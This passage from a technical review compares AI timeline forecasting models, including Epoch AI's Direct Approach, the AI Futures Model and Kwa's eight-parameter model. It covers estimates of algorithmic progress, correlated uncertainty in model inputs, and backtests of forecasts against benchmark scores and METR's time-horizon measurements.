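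φ is the number of times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) gives k an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a typical scientific paper has about 5,600) and φ a median of 53. At the midpoint of both ranges, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.0055. With the best balance of model size and data, the excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β), which is about −0.154 with the original Chinchilla values. Cutting the excess loss by a factor of 10 therefore takes about 10^6.5 times as much compute, so the forecast is very sensitive to k and φ, though only their ratio matters.

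In Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), outside researchers varied both inputs in Epoch AI's interactive version, which then had a median of 2033. The middle column below applies the formula to the midpoints of their ranges:

| Change | Extra computation implied | New median |
|---|---|---|
| Better judges: φ of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | 10^2.5 times | 2039 |
| Ten times as much text before detection | 10^6.5 times | 2057 |
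| Much better judges: φ of 2–5 | 10⁸ times | 2076 |

The requirement is an upper limit, so Epoch AI's model scales it down, and the increases in the simulation were smaller than these. Even so, each extra factor of ten delays the median by 2.4 years in the first row and 5.4 in the last. Growth slows in the model as spending approaches a maximum share of the world economy and algorithms approach a maximum efficiency, so a higher requirement is met in a period of slower growth.

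Changing the inputs to favor earlier dates had little effect, and the earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. Epoch AI had adjusted the distribution to reflect that no training run up to 10²⁵ FLOP had produced transformative AI, so the forecast can move much further toward later dates than toward earlier ones. In a separate notebook version of the model, the corrected fit of the Chinchilla scaling law moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and lowered the typical compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

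Hadshar also repeated the tournament comparison with this model in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs. Growth in spending again mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The estimate of current spending made very little difference.

The same model had a default median of 2036 in one outside test and 2033 in the other, and Epoch AI's page now gives 2029. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of revisions, which includes two bug fixes and new ranges for spending and algorithmic progress. But the technical appendix still contains older inputs. Its 80% range for algorithmic progress is 0.35 to 0.75 factors of ten a year, which Epoch AI replaced in July 2023. Its range for spending growth dates from before October 2023. One equation also takes the larger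 of two values where the text describes a cap. As written, it gives chips a 250-fold gain from specialisation immediately, instead of over about 24 years. Someone who wrote new code from the appendix would get a different forecast, although Epoch AI has published its own code.

### How fast algorithms improve

All three models use a rate of algorithmic progress as an input, and forecasters have taken that rate from a small and closely connected literature. An error in that literature would affect all three models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

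Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that an image-recognition model from 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. A line fitted to the paper's six data points shows the requirement halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers cannot optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow test. Alexander reports that later research suggests progress is faster than this rate for the most advanced systems. Measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and it is slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

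For the Direct Approach, Epoch AI took Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition and multiplied it by a guess at how progress in more general AI compares. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate for language models directly, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

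| Estimate or assumption | Halving time | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4× |
| Superforecasters, image recognition | 1.6 years | 1.5× |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 8 months | 2.8× |

The interval around the last estimate runs from a 1.8-fold to a 5.3-fold gain each year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 14 years at the slow end and 9 at the fast end. The result also depends on the equation that relates performance to model size, data and the year of publication, and other reasonable equations give somewhat different rates.

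*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. It reports tests of individual improvements in small models and a survey of others, which together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. Much of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Progress has therefore been much slower for small models than for large ones, and the measured rate depends on the scale of the models.

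If some algorithms help only at large scale, a slowdown in computing power would also slow measured algorithmic progress. This possibility is a problem for every model that multiplies software by physical compute. Crox lists a similar limit of Davidson's model, which is that algorithms might change how much each additional unit of computation achieves.

New techniques add to the difficulty. An August 2025 analysis by Ho and Arden Berg, listed in Epoch AI's research index *AI software progress*, found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Ho called algorithmic progress "the least understood driver of AI progress" in the title of a February 2026 guide.

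### Why a range for every input is not enough

Epoch AI's simulation gives most of its inputs a range, which answers Hobbhahn's objection to Biological Anchors. It can still understate the uncertainty, partly because it draws the inputs independently. A boom in AI investment would probably pay for more chips and more researchers, so spending and algorithms would both improve faster than expected. If two growth rates are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, the range of their sum is 22% wider than independent draws would give. The correlation could also be negative, which would make the range from independent draws too wide. Some tournament forecasters expected developers to work harder on efficiency when they ran short of computing power.

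The scaling-law inputs show how large that opposite error can be. Epoch AI draws B and β separately, although a larger B fits the data well only with a larger β. With B fixed at 411 and a training set of 100 billion tokens, raising β from one standard deviation below its central value to one above lowers the data term of the loss from 1.2 to 0.1. The Chinchilla experiments covered datasets of about that size and rule out most of this variation. Drawing the fitted values together as a set would avoid the problem.

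The ranges themselves are often guesses. Epoch AI obtained those for k and φ from an internal poll, and calls φ perhaps the most subjective input in the model. But data do not guarantee a good range either, as the estimates for yearly growth in training spending show:

| Source | Range for yearly growth |
|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 6.4–11% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 5.7–19.5% |
| Epoch AI, before October 2023 | 34–91% |
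| Epoch AI, from October 2023 | 146–246% |

Epoch AI's two 80% intervals do not overlap. It first used the trend for only the very largest training runs, then switched to the trend for all significant runs in its dataset. A simulation that used either range would have excluded nearly everything in the other. A forecaster's guesses about different inputs can also depend on each other even if the real quantities are independent. If a mistaken guess about one input produces an implausible date, the forecaster may adjust another input until the date looks reasonable, which would hide the mistake.

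Some quantities are never varied. Epoch AI's model fixes the price of a top chip at $5,000 and the maximum gain from chip specialisation at 250-fold. The milestone is also fixed, as is the assumption that enough computation will reach it. The superforecasters' answers suggest how much these choices matter. With their inputs, Biological Anchors gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. When the tournament's organisers asked the superforecasters directly, defining transformative AI as economic growth above 15% in a year, their median answer was 3.75%.

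## What changes when the structure of the model changes

Varying a model's inputs doesn't change its equations, so it can't reveal whether the equations omit something that slows research. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 rebuild of its AI 2027 model is a good test of how much the equations matter, because largely the same forecasters used mostly the same data. They changed how the model represents research, and the forecast date moved by several years.

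### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model covers three stages with one set of equations. The first ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The second ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which also matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model tracks how quickly the AI improves itself.

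The equations form a loop:

1. Effective compute determines the fraction of coding tasks that AI can do, along an S-shaped curve.
2. Human and AI coders share out the tasks. One task can barely substitute for another, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Extra coders also get in each other's way, so four times as much coding labour makes coding only about twice as fast.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
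4. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
5. Research effort improves software efficiency, S, at the rate S′ = S^(1−β) × effort. A higher β means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly.
6. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters use METR's time horizons at only one point in this loop. They estimate how the horizon grows with effective compute, extend that trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute required. That amount determines where the S-shaped curve reaches 100%.

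The time horizons are measurements, and the projections of computing power and staff start from real trends. Much of the rest is guesswork, including the horizon an automated coder needs, how much AI speeds up coding today, and how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. The group's 90% range for the last of these is 2 to 201 times.

The third stage depends heavily on research taste. If AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and taste grows in proportion to S^m, where S is software efficiency, then the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress therefore speeds up only if m is greater than β. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, that ratio is about 1.2, so progress slows. In the AI 2027 model, the ratio was about 0.7. Successive doublings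 still got faster in 38% of Lifland's new simulations.

In August 2026 Lifland raised two estimates of research taste after seeing results from an unpublished evaluation. With everything else held fixed, this raises m to about 0.29, still just below β. Putting Kokotajlo's estimates of the same two quantities into Lifland's version raises m to about 0.38, which is above β, so progress would speed up. The forecasters can therefore use the same equations and still disagree about whether self-improvement accelerates.

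*TasteVal* (2026) has since measured a related quantity, how efficiently AI systems use experimental compute. On its research tasks, this efficiency doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points. At the index's recent pace of 15 points a year, it would double about every four months. Using this rate in the AI Futures Model requires assuming that it also holds for research at the leading companies, and *TasteVal* describes the results as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

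### Why the rebuilt model gave a later date

With every input at Lifland's median, the new model gave a superhuman coder in December 2031. That was about three years later than the AI 2027 time horizon model with steady doubling, and five years later than the same model with superexponential growth. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
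| Experiments limited by computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first two rows, which total about three years, mainly reflect changes to the equations. The clearest new evidence, that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, accounts for about 0.6 years. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

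Some of the two-year item comes from problems with how the old model treated diminishing returns and interpolated uplift, which Lifland had already fixed during 2025. Measured from that corrected version, the rebuild moved his median by closer to three years than five. The shift also depends on whose inputs the model uses. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project that his shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

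### Kwa's model with eight parameters

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a much smaller version of the same loop in a note for METR. He built it in about 15 hours, partly because he found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to d, which sets how much faster each doubling of the time horizon gets. His version has no time horizons and no separate research taste. It has two equations:

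S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses to calculate time horizons. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Kwa's values |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
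| f | Fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | How much more labour and more computing power speed up research | Sum of 0.8 to 1, with α making up 12 to 35% of it |
| β | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v of 1.5 to 4.2 |

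The first equation gives the pace of software progress. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each remaining one, and at 99% automation, 100 times as much. But α is only about 0.21 at the middle of Kwa's ranges, so going from 50% to 99% automation speeds up research by a factor of just 2.3. Ten times as much computing power speeds it up about fivefold.

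To keep software improving fivefold a year, research output has to grow by a factor of 5^β each year, which is 1.6-fold if β is 0.3 and fivefold if β is 1. At Kwa's growth rates for labour and computing power, output grows about 2.2-fold a year before any further automation, so software progress would speed up at the bottom of his range for β and slow down at the top.

The second equation converts effective compute into automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes an e^(4.6/v)-fold increase in effective compute, which is about a thousandfold at the high end of Kwa's range for v and 240 million-fold at the low end. At January 2026 growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year, so the increase would take 2.7 years at the high end and 7.5 years at the low end.

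Kwa made three assumptions that he calls deliberately conservative:

- Time horizons don't grow superexponentially. The model starts from a fivefold yearly gain in software efficiency instead.
- AI never automates all of AI research, only a fraction that approaches 100%.
- No task can substitute for another, so the tasks left to humans always limit the pace.

Kwa's model also makes the date earlier by using a standard economic formula, the *Cobb-Douglas* production function, which puts no limit on the progress a fixed staff could make with unlimited computing power. The AI Futures Model includes such a limit. Kwa argues that this simplification matters little because the balance between labour and computing power doesn't change enough during the forecast.

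The resulting median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of findings. Kwa varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random, and found that β and v mattered most. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034. The median fell after 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. At 3.6, AI would have to become 37 times as efficient to go from doing 50% of the tasks to doing 73%.

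### Does the forecast survive simplification?

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". He also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

The two models give dates in the same range, but for different milestones. In the AI Futures Model, the S-shaped curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. A curve of the same steepness that levels off at 100%, as Kwa's does, would reach only 95% at that level. Getting from there to 99% takes almost two more years with the middle value of 1/v and January 2026 growth rates. So the difference in where the curves level off could explain part of the gap between Lifland's late 2030 date for coding and Kwa's 2032 date for research, and it could also hide some real disagreement.

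Kwa's model omits superexponential time horizons and still produces a date in the early 2030s, which is good evidence that such a date does not require them. The result is weaker evidence about the parts he kept. He describes his parameter values as "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", and his projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. His sensitivity analysis did not vary that projection or the shape of the automation curve. A reader who experimented with both found that much of the result depended on them, while adding bottlenecks delayed the date by perhaps two years. Kwa agreed that the shape of the curve was very important.

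Lifland objected that the simple model was "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa replied that his own views were much less certain than the model's output, and that he would need other models to explore later dates. The model's narrow range reflects the uncertainty in eight numbers, with its equations held fixed. It doesn't include the possibility that automation gets harder as it approaches 100%.

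They also disagreed about whether measuring uplift would help. Kwa argued that even rough estimates should make very late dates seem less likely, though he still gave them some weight. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation must be rising steeply. Continuing at that pace along his S-shaped curve gives 99% automation in late 2031. But the 37.5% came from an uplift of 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's website, which Lifland said was out of date and should have been 1.8. An uplift of 1.8 implies 44% automation and moves the 99% date about 20 months earlier, to early 2030. This sensitivity supports Lifland's view that uplift data were still too weak to narrow the range much.

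### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to prefer coding uplift anyway. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept the loop but added two ways to set the effective compute that an automated coder requires, one using coding uplift and the other using the leading AI company's revenue.

In the simplest version of the uplift method, the quantity (uplift − 1), which is the speedup beyond having no AI, doubles at regular intervals:

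months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
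| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The group prefers uplift mainly because its target is easier to estimate. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds only 0.7 doublings, whereas Kokotajlo's required time horizon of one year and Lifland's of 125 years are about seven doublings apart.

The weakness is in measuring today's uplift. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study, though METR thought selection effects biased the result downwards. An uplift of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, who probably overestimate it. The growth rate also depends on comparing two different statistics from Anthropic. The earlier was the median answer among 30 of its heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool, and the later was a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues also adjusted for the later model being unusually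 far ahead of Anthropic's trend, which lengthened the doubling time from about 2 months to 3.5.

The full model uses today's uplift and its growth rate to determine the automation curve, then calculates the point where AI can do all the coding. The revenue method assumes that revenue rises exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guess how much the leading company will earn when it gets an automated coder. They know that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

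All three methods gave similar dates. Each forecaster combined them, with the most weight on uplift, and then adjusted the result:

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

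The April revision changed the forecasts but used no new equations. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes to faster estimated growth in time horizons, coding agents becoming much more useful, and Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he required from three years to one. The August rebuild moved the medians by about half a year, much less than either the April revision or the December rebuild.

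The April and August dates are not fully comparable because in August the forecasters specified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this, and the AI Futures Project says some of its forecasters had already assumed it. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

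### When agreement between models counts as evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. How much confidence their agreement should add depends on whether the methods' errors are independent.

Suppose k forecasts have errors of the same typical size s, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is:

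s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

Averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Close agreement between forecasts does not show that this correlation is low. If each forecast has a typical error of s and the correlation is r, the typical difference between two forecasts is s × √(2 × (1 − r)), which shrinks as r rises. Forecasts that share most of their error will therefore agree closely even when that error is large.

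The three August methods differ mainly in how they set the threshold. They use the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same equations for how research improves software. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. The methods' agreement is better evidence about the threshold than about these shared projections and equations, since uplift, revenue and time horizons are different kinds of data. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

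The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a 5-month doubling time for uplift, longer than the Anthropic surveys suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Earlier models had already shaped their views, so the inputs these forecasters supply to a new model partly reflect the output of older ones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in December 2024 Lifland moved his median for human-level AI earlier, partly because of early versions of the AI 2027 model, and that in November 2025 he moved it later because of intermediate results from that model's successor.

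The models also share equations. Kwa writes that none of his model's components are new. In a July 2026 note on uplift among Anthropic's researchers, METR combined coding and other work with a Cobb-Douglas function, and compared this to the way the AI Futures Project combines labour and computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also makes acceleration depend on whether AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Agreement between these models therefore can't show that the equations they share are right.

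Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model are therefore more like two versions of one forecast than two independent forecasts. A more independent check would use different people, data and assumptions about what limits progress. The group's simple extrapolation of AI revenue from late 2025 is somewhat more independent, since it leaves out research altogether. It projected that revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But the same forecasters made this calculation, and it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

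### When more detail helps

Leaving a factor out of a model amounts to assuming it has no effect. The AI 2027 model had no term for experiment compute, so it treated research as never limited by computing power for experiments. Adding the term moved the forecast date by about a year. A new term improves the forecast, on average, if the error in estimating its effect is smaller than the effect itself. If experiment compute really delays the date by a year, adding the term helps if the estimate of that delay is typically off by six months, but makes the forecast worse if it is typically off by two years.

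Many of the newer terms are uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that the parameters Davidson added to represent automated research are about as uncertain as the older ones and dominate his model's output. But without those parameters, the model would have had no feedback from AI to research. Comparing Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model suggests that the extra detail matters less for when automation arrives than for what happens afterwards. Kwa forecasts only when automation arrives, because his model leaves out the superhuman research taste that could make later progress much faster.

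Detail also makes a model harder to check. Kwa noticed that changing d in the AI Futures Model altered the time from automated coder to superintelligence, though d was supposed to matter only before that period. Another user tested this on the model's website by setting d to 0.99, which gave an automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence four years and two months later. Restoring d and lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months gave almost the same two dates. The most likely explanation was that any delay pushes self-improvement into a period when computing power grows more slowly. Kwa, one of the field's most experienced modellers, hadn't been able to tell that the model was behaving as its equations implied.

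Forecasters could also extend a straight line through time without modelling what drives progress. One commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that someone predicting computer chips in 1990 would have done worse by modelling investment than by simply extending Moore's law. Another replied with a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which a model based on cumulative production did slightly better than one based on time alone. The two models were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially as well. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power to slow, which would make the two approaches give different forecasts. Past data can't yet test the newest part of these models because, as Kwa points out, AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

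## Testing forecasting methods on past data

A forecaster can learn something about a method that forecasts 2030 before that year arrives by withholding the most recent data and checking how well the method predicts them.

### How a backtest works

A backtest repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and set aside everything after it.
2. Fit the method to the data from before the cutoff.
3. Predict the values that came next.
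4. Score the predictions, move the cutoff later, and start again.

The horizons METR published in January 2026 are enough for a small example. A very simple method is to draw a line with a constant doubling time from GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, to the last model before the cutoff, and extend it to the next model.

| Last model before the cutoff | Fitted doubling time | Next model | Predicted | Measured | Error in doublings |
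|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 174 days | o3 (April 2025) | 74 min | 121 min | 0.7 too low |
| o3 | 150 days | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 204 min | 214 min | 0.1 too low |
| GPT-5 | 148 days | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 357 min | 320 min | 0.2 too high |

A common summary is the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Here it is about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. But these predictions are for only two to four months ahead. From the first cutoff, the same line gives 178 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, 0.8 doublings too low. A backtest with short gaps therefore provides little evidence about how accurate a forecast will be years ahead.

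A strict backtest uses the data as they stood at the cutoff. The example falls slightly short of this because it uses tasks that METR revised in January 2026, long after the first cutoff. On the original tasks, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 5.4 and 56 minutes, so the trend line through them has a doubling time of 211 days instead of 174. That line predicts a horizon of 137 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the horizon measured on those tasks was 289 minutes, so the error grows to 1.1 doublings.

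A backcast does not withhold data after a cutoff date, so the past data used to test the model may already have shaped it. A backcast can still reveal mistakes, as titotal's did with the interpolation error in AI 2027.

### Backtests of benchmark scores

In an early test, David Owen (2024) studied whether the computation used to train a language model predicts its scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. He could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Averages are easier to predict because errors partly cancel. If predictions for 25 tasks are each off by 20 points in independent directions, the average is typically off by only 4 points.

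Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They scored the methods only on leading models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten or, for the compute methods, those that no model trained with less computation had beaten.

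Two methods went straight from training computation or release date to a benchmark score, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability with a straight line, then converted that into a score. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The RMSE for each, in percentage points, was:

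| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In a separate test that included weaker models, release date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for computation. That makes sense because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Among the leading models, release date is a proxy for both growing computation and better algorithms.

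Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates and benchmark scores from Elo, because developers of leading models rarely disclose their training computation and Elo ratings were available for almost all of these models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, they forecast 54% for models in a simple setup and 87% for the best publicly known setups, though their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. Scores depend heavily on the setup; Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

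The forecast for the best setups was 6 points too high, a smaller error than the 9.5 points the backtest suggested. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and that was still about the best published score in January. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. AI 2027 did worse on the same benchmark. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, pointed out that AI 2027 had forecast 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%.

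One good result does not show that the method works over long periods. Some of the test windows in the backtest covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones. Their wide forecast intervals reflect this. They expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### METR's 2025 trend as a forward test

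METR published its trend in March 2025, so nobody could adjust it to fit what came next. Extending the trend from a one-hour horizon that month, at either the long-run pace or the faster recent one, gives a forecast for every later date:

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Longest measured horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.6 h | 2.4 h | 2.3 h (GPT-5) | Original |
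| November 2025 | 2.2 h | 4 h | 4.8 h (Opus 4.5) | Original |
| February 2026 | 3 h | 6.7 h | 12 h (Opus 4.6) | Revised |
| November 2026 | 7 h | 32 h | 27 h | New and harder |

The forecast of a doubling every 7 months was too slow. The horizon grew from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time implied a horizon of 6 to 13 hours by then, so the outcome was well above that range. In November 2025, the error wasn't yet clear because the forecast was still inside the very wide interval around Opus 4.5's horizon. By February, the forecast was below the whole interval for Opus 4.6.

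The last measurement comes from Kinniment and colleagues' capability report of 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks and some that a program can't score. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation, but did worse on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

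The change of tasks makes the comparison less exact. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months, yet METR reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, a 27-hour horizon in November implies a leading horizon of about 5 hours in February. So either the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate was too high. An overestimate is quite possible, since Barry's combined adjustments had already cut the figure to 5 hours 20 minutes.

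If the new tasks are harder, the 7-month forecast missed by more than the table suggests. For that forecast to be correct, the new tasks would have to lengthen measured horizons by a factor of 3.7. METR's previous revision changed no model's horizon by more than a factor of 2.3, so the conclusion that the 7-month trend was too slow looks fairly safe. The test can't distinguish between similar doubling times, however. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given 47 hours by November and doubling every 4 months would have given 32, and a change of tasks could easily produce a difference that large.

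The human completion times may also be biased. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. They would finish sooner, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth.

Changing the tasks can even change whether a forecast looks accurate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year as her median, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After Opus 4.6 appeared, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. Yet METR's November estimate on the changed tasks was 27 hours, close to her original median. She might well have been right to abandon that median for the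 old tasks, but METR could no longer use them to measure such long horizons reliably.

Success on METR's tasks also doesn't establish success at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't change the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. If that continues, a forecast could keep predicting METR's results correctly while becoming steadily less accurate about real research.

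### Why a good backtest can mislead

METR's record runs from early 2019 to late 2026, about 93 months, which is long enough for only four non-overlapping 20-month forecasts. Moving the cutoff one month at a time produces more than 70 forecasts, but neighbouring ones share 19 of their 20 months and mostly have the same errors. This history may also be unusual, and there is no second one to compare it with. The time horizons of leading models rose from about 3 minutes to 30 between early 2023 and late 2024, and Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are hardly any harder for AI. A line fitted to those years therefore reflects a period when longer horizons were easier to reach.

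Overlap between models causes a similar problem. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tested predictions of how particular models would do on particular BIG-bench tasks. The predictor sometimes forecast sudden jumps in ability that never happened. It did well when its training data included a similar model or a closely related task, so testing a method on models closely related to those in its training data makes it look better at predicting new systems than it is.

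When someone backtests six methods and reports the best, the winner depends partly on luck. Suppose all six have a true error of 12 points and chance moves each measured error by about 2 points. The lowest of six independent results would then average about 9.5, even though no method is better than the others. Pimpale and colleagues found differences in this range, and they warn that scores based on so few leading models are noisy. The remedy is to choose the method on one period and test it on a later one, but this uses up even more of a short record.

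A benchmark saturates as models approach its maximum score, and it then stops being informative. A forecast of 95% looks nearly perfect if the result is 98%, but the actual failure rate is less than half the forecast rate. Time horizons have no maximum, so saturation instead widens the intervals around the estimates. By Cotra's count in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast starting from one hour in March 2025 would have fallen within that interval with any doubling time between 1.8 and 4.6 months.

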